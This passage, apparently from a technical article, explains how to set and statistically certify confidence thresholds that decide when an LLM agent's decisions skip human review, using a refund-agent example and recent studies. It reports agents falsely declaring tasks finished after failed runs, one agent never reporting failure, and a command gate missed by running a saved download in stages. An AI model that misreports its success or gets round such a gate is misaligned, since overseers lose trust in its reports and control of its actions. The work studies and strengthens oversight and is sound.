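Answering questions is quite different from paying refunds. Wu and Lim (2026), in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, tested a gate on the individual steps of agents that use software tools. The typed decision model Jev chooses the next step from a fixed list, and the system carries it out if Jev's confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise a stronger language model takes over, as a clerk does at the retailer.

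On 100 simulated tasks with a threshold of 0.5, the gate let the agent carry out 69% of its decisions without the stronger model. Of these 251 decisions, 250 were valid, and the agent recovered from the other one. All 65 tasks that never used the stronger model succeeded.

The ECE was 0.129, which would have failed a strict calibration requirement. The threshold still worked because the score ranked decisions well. Its AURC was 0.019, compared with 0.145 for handing over the same share of decisions at random. Nearly every decision scored at or above 0.5 was valid, so scores of 0.6 or 0.7 must usually have understated the chance that a decision was valid, which is safer than overstating it. The result is weaker evidence about stricter thresholds, because there was only one error left to remove. At 0.95, coverage fell to 44% and all the accepted decisions were valid.

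Wu and Lim then found a kind of decision for which the confidence score was unreliable. On questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use, Jev chose the right function 98.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 52.0% over 100 cases when it had to decide whether to call a function at all. Its wrong calls had an average confidence of 0.778, so many of them would pass a threshold of 0.7.

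The same weakness appeared in a controlled experiment with 1,440 decisions. Jev made no errors in choosing tools, retrieving information or following a workflow, but it was right on 69% of decisions about whether to ask for clarification and 51% of those about whether an action was too risky. In the refund case, judging whether the file contains enough evidence to pay, as with the missing parcel, is harder than selecting the payment tool once the agent has decided to pay. A calibration set dominated by routine steps would give a high average accuracy but little evidence of how well the agent makes those harder judgments.

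An agent can also be about equally accurate in two settings but make more harmful errors in one of them. In another experiment, Wu and Lim varied the most tempting wrong option. Jev wrongly committed to an irreversible action in 10.0% of decisions when that option was an irreversible change, and in 1.7% when it was a request for more information. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 83% and 84%.

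Jev is one commercial model, the main tasks were simulated, and many were easy enough for current models to solve every time. The 99.6% figure therefore applies to routine decisions in a controlled environment. It is good evidence that a poorly calibrated score can still be useful for choosing which decisions need human review, but weak evidence that this would work for refunds.

### Agents judging whole tasks

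Applying a confidence threshold to finished work requires an estimate of the probability that the entire task succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models of early 2026 on 100 software repairs. After an agent wrote a repair, a second agent built on the same model inspected it and estimated the probability that it was correct.

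In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, a much harder test. They asked it to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve, with a probability for each. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated, then compared its forecasts with its results on the other 87.

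| Task | Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Software repair | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Software repair | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
| Open conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |

All four were badly overconfident, but the forecasts for the conjectures were still informative. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 0.75 or higher and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use such scores to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to skip checking the proofs, since the model failed on most of even the highest-rated conjectures.

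When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence scores for repairs, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But the scores still ranked successful repairs above failed ones at a rate close to chance. The rescaled scores would therefore have to cluster around the 35% success rate, and a threshold of 0.99 would send every repair to a person. A calibration test would correctly prevent automation here, but it would not give the operator a way to achieve it.

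Calibration improved somewhat when Kaddour and colleagues told the inspecting agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell about equally for good and bad repairs, so the ranking did not improve. With Claude, they fell more for bad repairs and the ROC-AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though 100 tasks are too few to rule out chance.

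Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, found good calibration with almost no discrimination in a small coding agent, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on Python tasks. The agent's rescaled token probabilities had an ECE of 0.002 but a ROC-AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance. A probe on its internal states had a worse ECE, 0.040, but a much better ROC-AUC, 0.78. The probe was the better basis for a gate, as it had been for Alves and Vermeersch.

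Results are better for some kinds of work. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer difficult research questions by searching the web and state their confidence at every step. At the last step, stated confidence reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals they tested exceeded 0.60, because the agents often abandoned one line of search for another. This favours applying a confidence threshold to the finished decision rather than to an early draft.

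A good ROC-AUC may also reflect the difficulty of the tasks more than the quality of the work. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measures the two separately for a seven-billion-parameter agent doing simulated household tasks. The agent's confidence distinguished tasks it tended to complete from tasks it tended to fail with a ROC-AUC of 0.88, but successful from failed attempts at the same task with a ROC-AUC of only 0.65. A simple count of the steps taken did better on attempts at the same task, at 0.75. The retailer's score could likewise identify difficult claims well but miss the occasional careless decision on an easy one.

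Some systems use no numerical confidence score and instead treat the agent's report that it has finished as a sign of success. *CURA* (2026) compares two computer-use agents on the same 361 tasks. When the agents reported success, the stronger one was right 80.7% of the time and the weaker one 44.9%. The stronger agent never reported failure, although it failed 71 tasks, while the weaker one reported failure 142 times.

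Small changes to an agent's environment can make these announcements less reliable. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes agents working on websites that the researchers had tampered with. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared themselves finished in at least 99% of runs, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. In one failed run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message, and stopped without checking the order's status. A refund agent that trusts a payment system's confirmation could make the same mistake with high confidence.

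### Difficulty and choice of model

Overconfidence tends to grow with task difficulty. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested overestimated its success on 1,140 short Python tasks, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could solve. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to predict their success at command-line tasks. The predictions were 13 to 38 percentage points too high on the easier of two benchmarks and 15 to 41 points too high on the harder one. The models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

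Models that are overconfident on hard questions can be underconfident on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and all but the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder or easier.

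To isolate difficulty, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess a person's age at death within a given margin. Life tables give the true probability that such a guess is right. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their actual chance of being right was 9.6%. Across the full range of margins, models trained to reason before answering were much better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

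A mixed calibration set can hide the hard-easy effect because overconfidence on hard cases cancels underconfidence on easy ones. Suppose that, at a score of 0.95, the agent is right on 99% of damaged-item claims and 91% of missing-parcel claims. In equal numbers they average 95%, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. If a courier strike raises missing-parcel claims to 80% of the group, accuracy drops to 92.6% even though the agent hasn't changed. The retailer can detect the problem in advance by testing each type of claim separately.

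The choice of model matters as much as the type of question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 commercial models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Brier scores ranged from 0.103, for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. One person took the same test with internet access and a minute per question, and scored 0.105.

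These Brier scores reflect accuracy as well as calibration, so they don't rank the models on calibration alone. Even so, Flash-Lite was one of Google's newest models in the test and scored worse than the company's previous generation, which suggests that an upgrade may worsen calibration. A retailer whose supplier replaces the model therefore has to run the calibration test again, even if the new model is more accurate.

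### The quality of the labels

All these measures assume the labels are right. Alves and Vermeersch counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer or closely overlapped with one. When they graded the same model answers against a single reference answer per question instead of several, measured accuracy fell from 81% to 74% and the probe's reliability error fell by about half.

The retailer's labels come from clerks' rulings and later complaints. If a fraudulent photograph fooled the clerk, the calibration set records the payment as correct, and an agent that pays the same claim is scored as correct too. Suppose the retailer has found only half of the errors among the 6,000 claims at 0.995. The true selective risk is then 1% rather than the measured 0.5%, and errors cost an average of $4 per auto-advanced claim, as much as a review.

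With accurate labels, the test would show how well the score ranks settled claims and how closely it matches the agent's accuracy on them on average. It would not show whether the clerks would have done better on those claims, or how the score behaves on claims unlike them. The true error rate may also differ from the 0.5% observed (30 errors in 6,000 decisions). Another sample of the same size might well contain 24 or 36 errors, so the retailer still needs an upper limit on the error rate that allows for sampling variation.

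## Guarantees for a threshold chosen from data

An upper confidence bound provides such a limit. It is the largest error rate that the data do not rule out at a stated confidence, usually 95%. Suppose the retailer first tries the gate on a small calibration set, in which 500 claims reach the threshold and the agent decides 3 of them wrongly. The observed selective risk is 0.6%, below the 1% at which errors cost as much as reviews. But an agent with a true error rate slightly above 1.5% would make three or fewer errors in 500 about one time in twenty, so at 95% confidence the retailer can rule out only rates above about 1.5%. At that rate, errors would cost about $6 per auto-advanced claim, more than the $4 cost of a review.

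More data narrows the gap. With 30 errors in 6,000 decisions, the observed rate is 0.5% and the 95% upper bound is 0.68%.

Choosing the threshold from the same data can also make it look safer than it is. If the true error rate above a threshold is 1.5%, the observed rate in a sample of 500 accepted claims will be 1% or less about 24% of the time. A retailer that tries many thresholds has many chances to find one that looks safe only by luck, so the most permissive threshold that looks safe is likely to do worse on new claims. This may be part of the reason the linear text classifier missed its accuracy target in Alves and Vermeersch's held-out test.

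### One procedure, step by step

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set out a procedure for question answering that corrects for both problems. The retailer could apply it to the 10,000 settled claims as follows:

1. Fix the tolerated error rate and the confidence level before looking at any results. The retailer chooses 1%, from its costs, and 95%.
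2. List the candidate thresholds in advance. Here there are four: 0.995, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.50.
3. At each threshold, count the accepted decisions (n) and the errors among them (k).
4. Divide the 5% chance of being misled by the number of candidates, which leaves 1.25% for each.
5. Compute the exact binomial upper bound at each threshold, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors in n decisions would have a probability of only 1.25%.
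6. Take the lowest threshold whose bound is at or below 1%. If there is none, the procedure returns no threshold.

In symbols, the bound b in step 5 solves

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.0125,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j decisions out of n.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 6,000 | 30 | 0.5% | 0.75% |
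| 0.95 | 8,000 | 150 | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 0.85 | 9,500 | 300 | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| 0.50 | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% | 5.5% |

Only the 0.995 threshold passes, so the gate may auto-advance 60% of claims. A looser target of 2% would give the same result, because the observed error rate at 0.95 is under 2% but the bound is not. If the true rate is that close to 2%, the retailer would need more than 60,000 accepted claims to show that it is below the target.

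Step 4 is the Bonferroni correction. Each candidate has at most a 1.25% chance that its bound falls below its true error rate, so the chance that this happens to any of the four is at most 5%. When data are plentiful, the correction raises the bound only slightly. With 40 candidates instead of four, the bound at 0.995 rises to 0.84%. But for the small sample with 3 errors in 500, testing 40 candidates instead of one raises the bound from 1.5% to 2.5%.

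The choice of formula matters more at low error rates. Dong and Shinnou also offer a simpler bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin that depends only on the sample size and the confidence level. For 3 errors in 500 it gives 6.1%, four times the exact figure. Their printed algorithm also contains a mistake. It tests every observed score at the full 5% and omits the correction that their theorem requires.

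The procedure depends only on how the score ranks decisions, so the guarantee holds even if the score is badly calibrated. The guarantee applies to all decisions above the threshold taken together, not specifically to those just above it.

### Searching more efficiently

Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same exact bound with a quicker search. The algorithm sorts the calibration cases by confidence and starts in the middle. If the bound there meets the target, it tries a more permissive threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. With 5,000 cases this takes 13 steps, so each step gets one thirteenth of the permitted chance of error.

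They tested it on a network that misclassified about 6.5% of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They used about 5,000 photographs for calibration and another 5,000 for testing, and required 99.9% confidence that the error rate would stay within the target. With a target of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of the test photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% wrong. Both error rates were just under their targets, so the guarantee reduced coverage only slightly.

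*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate threshold, the hypothesis is that its error rate exceeds the target, and the operator may use the threshold only if a test rejects that hypothesis. The operator can use any multiple-testing method, including some that are less conservative than Bonferroni.

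One of these is fixed-sequence testing. The retailer decides on an order in advance, usually from the strictest threshold to the most permissive, and tests each at the full 5% level until one fails. No correction for the number of candidates is needed, because the retailer can choose an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. In the refund example, the bound is now 0.68% at 0.995, which passes, and 2.1% at 0.95, which fails and ends the search.

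Testing the strictest threshold first can end the search too early. If that threshold accepted only 100 claims, its bound would be 3% even with no errors, and the search would stop before reaching a threshold with enough data. In their test on images, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 cases. They also describe a version that starts the search at several thresholds and divides the 5% among them.

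Geifman and El-Yaniv's method and Learn then Test both give high-probability bounds. If many retailers each drew a calibration set and followed the procedure, at most 5% would get a threshold whose true error rate exceeded the target. Both guarantees require the calibration cases to be independent draws from the same distribution as future cases, so they no longer hold if that distribution shifts.

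### Controlling the average

Conformal methods provide a different kind of guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) bounds the average loss on the next case, averaged over both possible calibration sets and possible new cases. It assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent draws.

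The adjustment for sample size is small. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the retailer adds one imaginary error and one imaginary case to its calibration results, then takes the lowest threshold at which the adjusted error rate meets the target. When the loss counts auto-advanced errors as a share of all claims, the adjusted rate is 31/10,001, or 0.31%, at a threshold of 0.995 and 151/10,001, or 1.51%, at 0.95.

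A guarantee on the average error rate can hold even when the rate varies widely between calibration sets. If half of all calibration sets led to a true error rate of 0.2% and the other half to 1.8%, the average would be 1% and the guarantee would hold. A retailer calibrates once and then uses that threshold for months, so a high-probability bound is usually closer to what it needs.

Conformal risk control also requires that the loss never rise when the threshold becomes stricter. Selective risk can rise. Suppose 500 claims have confidence scores of at least 0.99, with 3 errors among them, and 200 of those claims score at least 0.995, with 2 errors. Raising the threshold from 0.99 to 0.995 removes one error but also 299 correct decisions, so the error rate rises from 0.6% to 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss can rise, their method can miss its target by almost any amount.

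One solution is to control the share of all cases that end in an unreviewed error, as in the calculation above. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) does this for language models, using conformal risk control to limit the overall probability of a confident wrong answer. That share never increases as the threshold rises. But it is a weak target for a gate. If a gate auto-advances 20% of claims and gets 5% of those wrong, the overall rate is only 1%, while each auto-advanced claim costs $20 in expected errors. A gate that accepts nothing also meets the target, as the paper points out.

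Several papers from 2026 extend the average guarantee to selective risk. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) does so by measuring stability, meaning how far the chosen threshold moves when one case is removed from the data. If it moves past five cases on average in a set of 10,000, the guarantee at a 1% target loosens by about 0.1 percentage points. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) limits the search to a finite list of candidate thresholds, so the excess risk grows only with the logarithm of the list's length and shrinks as the calibration set grows.

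Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show why such an allowance is necessary. They construct a case with independent data where an existing rule misses its target on average. The rule takes the most permissive threshold that passes on the calibration set. They also note that slack in selective risk equals slack in expected loss divided by coverage, so a slack of 0.1 points becomes 2 points for a gate that accepts 5% of cases.

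The repair starts from a threshold shown to be safe on separate data, then loosens it to accept a limited number of additional cases. In the refund example, a threshold with 60% coverage and a known error rate of 0.5% leaves room for 0.6 × 0.5% = 0.3% more errors, or about 30 in 10,000 claims. One version of the method assumes that every newly accepted claim could be wrong, so it would let the retailer accept only about 30 more claims, which is safe but adds almost nothing to coverage.

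| Method | What it controls | Type of guarantee | Assumption about cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | Selective risk | High probability | Independent, same distribution |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues, Learn then Test | Selective risk and many other error rates | High probability | Independent, same distribution |
| Dong and Shinnou | Selective risk | High probability | Stated as exchangeable, but the proof uses independence |
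| Angelopoulos and colleagues, conformal risk control | Losses that never rise with a stricter threshold | Average | Exchangeable |
| Angelopoulos | Selective risk, with added slack | Average | Exchangeable |
| Wang and colleagues | Selective risk | Average, with high confidence that the starting threshold is safe | Independent, same distribution |

Other recent work applies these guarantees to language models that judge the output of other models. *SCOPE* (2026) has a model compare two answers and accepts the verdict only when the model's uncertainty is low enough to keep the expected error rate among accepted verdicts within a limit. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a second stage, which evaluates uncertain cases in another way before abstaining. It sets both thresholds jointly, with a Clopper–Pearson guarantee, and achieves higher coverage than a single stage. The retailer could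 similarly try a slower automatic check on a doubtful claim before paying a clerk to review it.

### When calibration cases are not independent

Ten claims about one faulty batch of coffee machines contain less information than ten unrelated claims, because an agent that misjudges one will probably misjudge the others. The exact binomial bound assumes that all ten are independent. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this assumption in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*.

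They studied a job that people usually do by hand, reading the record of an agent's run and deciding whether the agent completed its task. A judge model scores each run. A gate rejects runs that score below one threshold as failures, releases runs that score above another as successes, and sends the rest to a person. The researchers tested this on seven collections of runs, covering customer-service tools, command-line work, websites and code repair. Most collections contain many attempts at each task. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together because some tasks are harder than others.

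The correlation was especially strong in a collection of simple web tasks, which two small agents had each attempted eight times. The test portion had 512 runs of 32 tasks, and the correlation between outcomes on the same task was 0.80. A standard formula, the design effect, converts this into a loss of information:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation. With 16 runs per task, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.80 = 13, so the 512 runs carry about as much information as 39 independent ones.

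Gan and colleagues applied the standard procedure, with 40 candidate thresholds, exact binomial bounds and a Bonferroni correction. For an error budget of 20%, it chose a threshold that let the judge decide 98% of the runs. They then drew 32 tasks at random from the collection with replacement, kept all the runs of each task drawn, and recalculated the error rate. The error rate exceeded the budget in 17.5% of 3,000 such resamples, above the guaranteed limit of 5%. With a budget of 10%, it did so in 6.9%.

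The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the 5% applies to the true error rate over all future tasks, while the resamples measure the error rate on batches of 32 tasks, which would vary even if the threshold were sound. In simulations where the researchers knew the true rate, the standard procedure almost never failed to meet its guarantee, even in three designs meant to make it fail. On the other collections, the resampled error rate exceeded the budget at most 3.2% of the time. The 17.5% is therefore good evidence that batches of clustered cases can exceed the budget far more often than an operator expects, but weaker evidence that the threshold's long-run error rate was too high.

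Their fix, TaskBoot, uses the same resampling to choose the threshold. It draws whole tasks from the calibration set many times and computes the error rate at each candidate threshold in every draw. A candidate passes only if its error rate stays within the budget in all but 0.125% of draws, which is the 5% allowance divided among 40 candidates. In simulations with as few as 20 tasks, the true error rate of the chosen threshold exceeded the budget in at most 1% of trials.

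The repair usually reduces coverage only slightly. On the web collection with a 10% budget, coverage fell from 85.9% to 78.9% with a fine-tuned judge, and from 85.7% to 83.2% with the original one. Coverage stayed the same on the customer-service collection and rose on a collection of live websites. Methods with stricter proofs, which keep one run per task or bound the average error per task, certified no automation on any of the seven collections.

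TaskBoot has no such proof for small samples, and it can underestimate low error rates. If the calibration runs above a threshold contain no errors, neither will any resample of them, so the method estimates the error rate as zero. On a collection with only 21 test runs of seven tasks, it approved automating 61.9% of the runs, a figure that Gan and colleagues decline to rely on. Their budgets of 10% and 20% are far looser than the retailer's 1%. For 3 errors in 500 independent claims, resampling at 95% confidence would give an upper limit of about 1.2%, below the exact bound of 1.5%.

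The results are also less encouraging for a gate that carries out decisions. Nearly all the certified automation consisted of rejecting failed runs. Releasing runs as successes, which is closer to automatically advancing a refund, did not qualify on any collection with a 10% budget. The agents succeeded on fewer than half of the runs in every collection, so there were few successes the judges could identify with confidence. Automatic release might work better for a refund agent that is right 95% of the time.

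A stronger judge did not always help. GPT-5.6 Sol could take over 70.4% of the work on live websites but none on the customer-service runs. A trained model with four billion parameters could take over 58.5% and 29.7%, respectively. Recalibrating GPT-5.6 Sol's scores would not have changed its result.

Suppose the retailer's claims come in groups of nine about the same seller, with a correlation of 0.5 between errors in a group. The design effect is then 5, so the 6,000 accepted claims with 30 errors count as 1,200 independent claims with 6 errors. The upper bound on the error rate at the 0.995 threshold rises from 0.75% to 1.2%, and the threshold no longer passes. Lonkar warns of the same correlation among invoices from one supplier's template and pages from one bank statement. The retailer can reduce it by sampling claims across many sellers, couriers and weeks instead of taking 10,000 consecutive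 ones.

### Groups hidden by the average

Like a mixed calibration set, a guarantee for all claims together can conceal a group in which the agent does badly. Suppose the 6,000 claims above 0.995 consist of these two types:

| Type of claim | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged item | 5,700 | 12 | 0.2% |
| Missing parcel | 300 | 18 | 6.0% |
| All | 6,000 | 30 | 0.5% |

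The threshold passes when all claims are tested together. But each missing-parcel claim it exempts from review has an expected cost of $24, six times the price of a review, and the customers who make these claims receive most of the wrong refusals. The overall guarantee also depends on the mix of claims staying the same.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested three small language models on multiple-choice questions. A moderate change in the mix of questions caused a single threshold to exceed its 10% error budget in up to 47% of trials.

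The method gives each group of questions its own threshold. The groups form a tree, for example with all questions at the top, then subjects, then difficulty levels within each subject. The system first looks for a threshold in the most specific group that a question belongs to. If that group has no approved threshold, or the confidence score falls below it, the system tries the next broader group. Each broader threshold must pass its test on the cases that reach it, which are often harder than average because the system has already accepted the easier ones at narrower levels.

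Testing many groups raises the same problem as testing many thresholds, so Salem and colleagues divide the permitted chance of error among the groups. The strict version of their guarantee also requires separate calibration data for each level of the tree. They mainly used a version that keeps coverage higher by sharing data between levels, but its guarantee is somewhat looser.

On one set of science questions, the method eliminated violations in 500 trials for the two stronger models, but coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. Without the levels of difficulty, violations returned to 11%. On a harder set of questions, the models either answered nothing or, in one case, still slightly exceeded the budget in the worst group.

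The retailer tests two types of claim at four thresholds, so each of the eight tests is allowed a 0.625% chance of error. Damaged-item claims pass at a threshold of 0.995, where the bound on their error rate is about 0.42%. Missing-parcel claims fail, so clerks review those 300 claims, which costs $1,200 and could prevent up to $7,200 in errors.

With eight tests and a 1% target, a group needs at least 505 accepted claims to pass, even if every decision is correct. A retailer that splits its claims by product, courier, country and language will soon have groups smaller than that. It can merge similar groups or keep reviewing the small ones. The guarantee covers only the groups the retailer has defined, so if the agent mishandles claims about gifts and gifts are not a separate group, those errors will be hidden in the error rate of a larger group.

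### When no threshold qualifies

When every candidate threshold fails, Dong and Shinnou's procedure reports that the requested error rate is unattainable with the current model and score, and Learn then Test returns no setting. Lonkar turns this into a deployment rule. If no threshold meets all the limits on a calibration set, the system does not qualify to run without review, and the operator may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

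The retailer must also fix its target before the test. Suppose the target is 1%, but the best bound is 1.2%, so the retailer decides to accept 1.5%. If the bound had been 1.6%, it might have accepted 2%. If the retailer raises the target to fit whatever bound it gets, the test can't fail, so passing is no evidence of safety. The retailer based the 1% target on the costs of reviews and errors, which don't depend on the test result.

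A retailer may have a good reason to change the target later. If higher clerk wages double the cost of a review to $8, the break-even error rate becomes 2%. The retailer should then set the new target before collecting a fresh calibration set, and test on that set.

An agent that fails the test may still be safe. With 3 errors in 500 claims, the true error rate may well be below 1%, but the retailer doesn't have enough data to show it. It can label more claims, improve the score, or restrict the gate to types of claim that pass on their own. But each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Five independent attempts at 95% confidence have up to a 23% chance of approving an unsafe threshold at least once. Checking the bound after every hundred new labels and stopping at the first pass causes the same problem. To avoid it, the retailer can fix the sample size in advance or divide the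 5% risk of error among the attempts it plans to make. Until a threshold passes, a clerk reviews every claim.

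## Track records gathered under human review

While clerks review every claim, their rulings form a track record, a count of the agent's successes and failures in actual use. If clerks have approved the agent's last 300 proposals, it seems natural to stop checking. Some systems let an agent act alone after a set number of approvals in a row, whatever its confidence score.

### The failure-free bound

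Suppose an agent fails on a fraction e of its actions and the failures are independent. The chance that it gets through N actions without a failure is (1 − e)ᴺ. To rule out a failure rate of e at 95% confidence, the operator needs a clean run so long that an agent with that failure rate would complete it only 5% of the time:

(1 − e)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

At the retailer's limit of 1%, N rounds up to 299. This applies the exact binomial bound from the threshold tests to a record with no errors. Because ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small, N is roughly 3/e. Equivalently, after N runs without a failure, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

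Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use the formula to criticise the common practice of promoting an agent after ten clean approvals. Both work for Pheo, which sells OATS, a gate for agents' commands, and they tested no competing product. OATS sorts each command into one of 33 types of action, such as editing documentation or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). It keeps a separate count for each type on each resource, such as a code repository. An approval adds one to the count, and a rejection resets it to zero. For 20 of the types, the gate stops requiring approval once the count reaches a set number, 10 by default. The other 13 always need approval, a permanent floor like the one discussed earlier.

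Ten approvals leave a failure rate of 25.9% unexcluded, because an agent that fails that often still gets through ten actions cleanly 5% of the time. Taneja and Weber propose choosing the number by how much failure the operator will tolerate:

| Tolerated failure rate | Clean approvals in a row | Average reviews needed, with resets | Proposed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 | Documentation, tests, reading files |
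| 5% | 59 | 392 | Ordinary shell commands |
| 2% | 149 | 965 | Business logic, merging code |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 | Illustration only |

The product doesn't work this way yet and applies the same number to every type it can promote. The column of average reviews assumes that the agent fails at exactly the tolerated rate. An agent that fails 1% of the time would need about 81 reviews on average, not 392, to collect 59 approvals in a row.

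Even so, the numbers are high for work that comes up rarely. In a trial where an agent installed 53 add-on packages, the gate paused for human approval about three times per package, mostly over ordinary shell commands. Taneja and Weber estimate that 392 approvals would take about 143 installations at that rate. They also note that users who get more prompts than they can read tend to switch on unattended mode, where no one reads any prompts.

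The refund agent has the opposite problem. It handles 12,000 high-scoring claims a month, so the retailer collects 299 in less than a day. If the count restarts after every rejection, an agent with a 2% error rate, twice the limit, will eventually get 299 approvals in a row by luck. This takes about 21,000 claims on average, or less than two months. Restarting the count gives the agent a new attempt after every failure, but the 95% confidence applies only to a single run of claims chosen in advance.

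The rule is also hard on good agents, since one with a 0.5% error rate has only a 22% chance of handling 299 claims without an error. The retailer would do better to fix the number of claims beforehand and count all the errors. The earlier test did this, and its 30 errors in 6,000 claims gave an upper bound of 0.68% on the error rate.

### What the bound means for the next action

The 25.9% figure is the highest failure rate that ten clean actions don't rule out, not the chance that the eleventh action fails. The true rate may be far lower. Calculating the chance that the eleventh action fails also requires a judgment of how likely each failure rate was before the record began. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, the chance is 1/12, or 8.3%, as Taneja and Weber calculate. If half of all such agents fail 1% of the time and the other half fail 25% of the time, the chance is 2.4%.

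Ten approvals are too few to justify promoting an agent, even if its next action is likely to succeed. They can't reliably distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. They are also weak evidence about a longer run of actions. If every failure rate was equally likely at the start, an agent with ten approvals and no failures has about a 52% chance of completing the next ten actions without a failure. For longer records, the chance of repeating the whole run without a failure is close to one half.

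### From one action to many

The formula assumes independent trials, but an agent's actions on one resource are similar, so its failures cluster, as they do in calibration sets. If the retailer's 299 approvals are only as informative as 60 independent ones, the bound is about 5% instead of 1%.

Actions of one type can also differ in ways that the gate doesn't detect. In Taneja and Weber's benchmark, OATS recognised a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it, a type that always needs approval, but it missed all three test cases that saved the script first and ran it afterwards. After fifty-nine approvals of harmless shell commands, an agent could therefore run downloaded code in stages with no human check.

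A low failure rate per action can still mean frequent failures. Taneja and Weber calculate that, at a rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions bring five failures on average and a 99.3% chance of at least one. This is tolerable for refunds, because the retailer's 1% limit already accounts for the cost of each error. Where a single failure would be serious, the operator should first set a limit on the chance of any failure over the whole period. A 5% limit over 1,000 actions requires a failure rate of about 0.005% per action, and supporting that rate takes about 58,000 runs without a failure.

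An operator who promotes many types of action at once is more likely to promote at least one wrongly. Taneja and Weber consider 100 types, each with a separate count tested at 95% confidence. If every type fails at exactly the tolerated rate, about five will pass anyway, and the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%. Fewer would pass wrongly if most types were much safer than that. The operator can divide the 5% chance of error among the 100 types, as with multiple thresholds, but at a 5% tolerance this raises the required run of approvals from 59 to 149.

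### The reviewer's part in the record

Selection is a more serious problem. A person reviewed every action in the record, and promoting the agent removes that reviewer. The retailer needs to know the failure rate without review, but the record only puts an upper bound on the rate with review. Taneja and Weber know of no way to work out the unreviewed failure rate from the approvals alone.

The size of the gap depends on what the retailer counts as a failure and on the reviewer catch rate, the share of wrong decisions that clerks stop. The overconfident agent from earlier gets 240 of the 12,000 high-scoring claims wrong, an error rate of 2%. The retailer could count as failures either the wrong proposals that clerks reject or the errors that clerks miss and that show up later as complaints and losses.

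| Clerks catch | Errors rejected | Errors that get past | Error rate judged by rejections | Error rate judged by later losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
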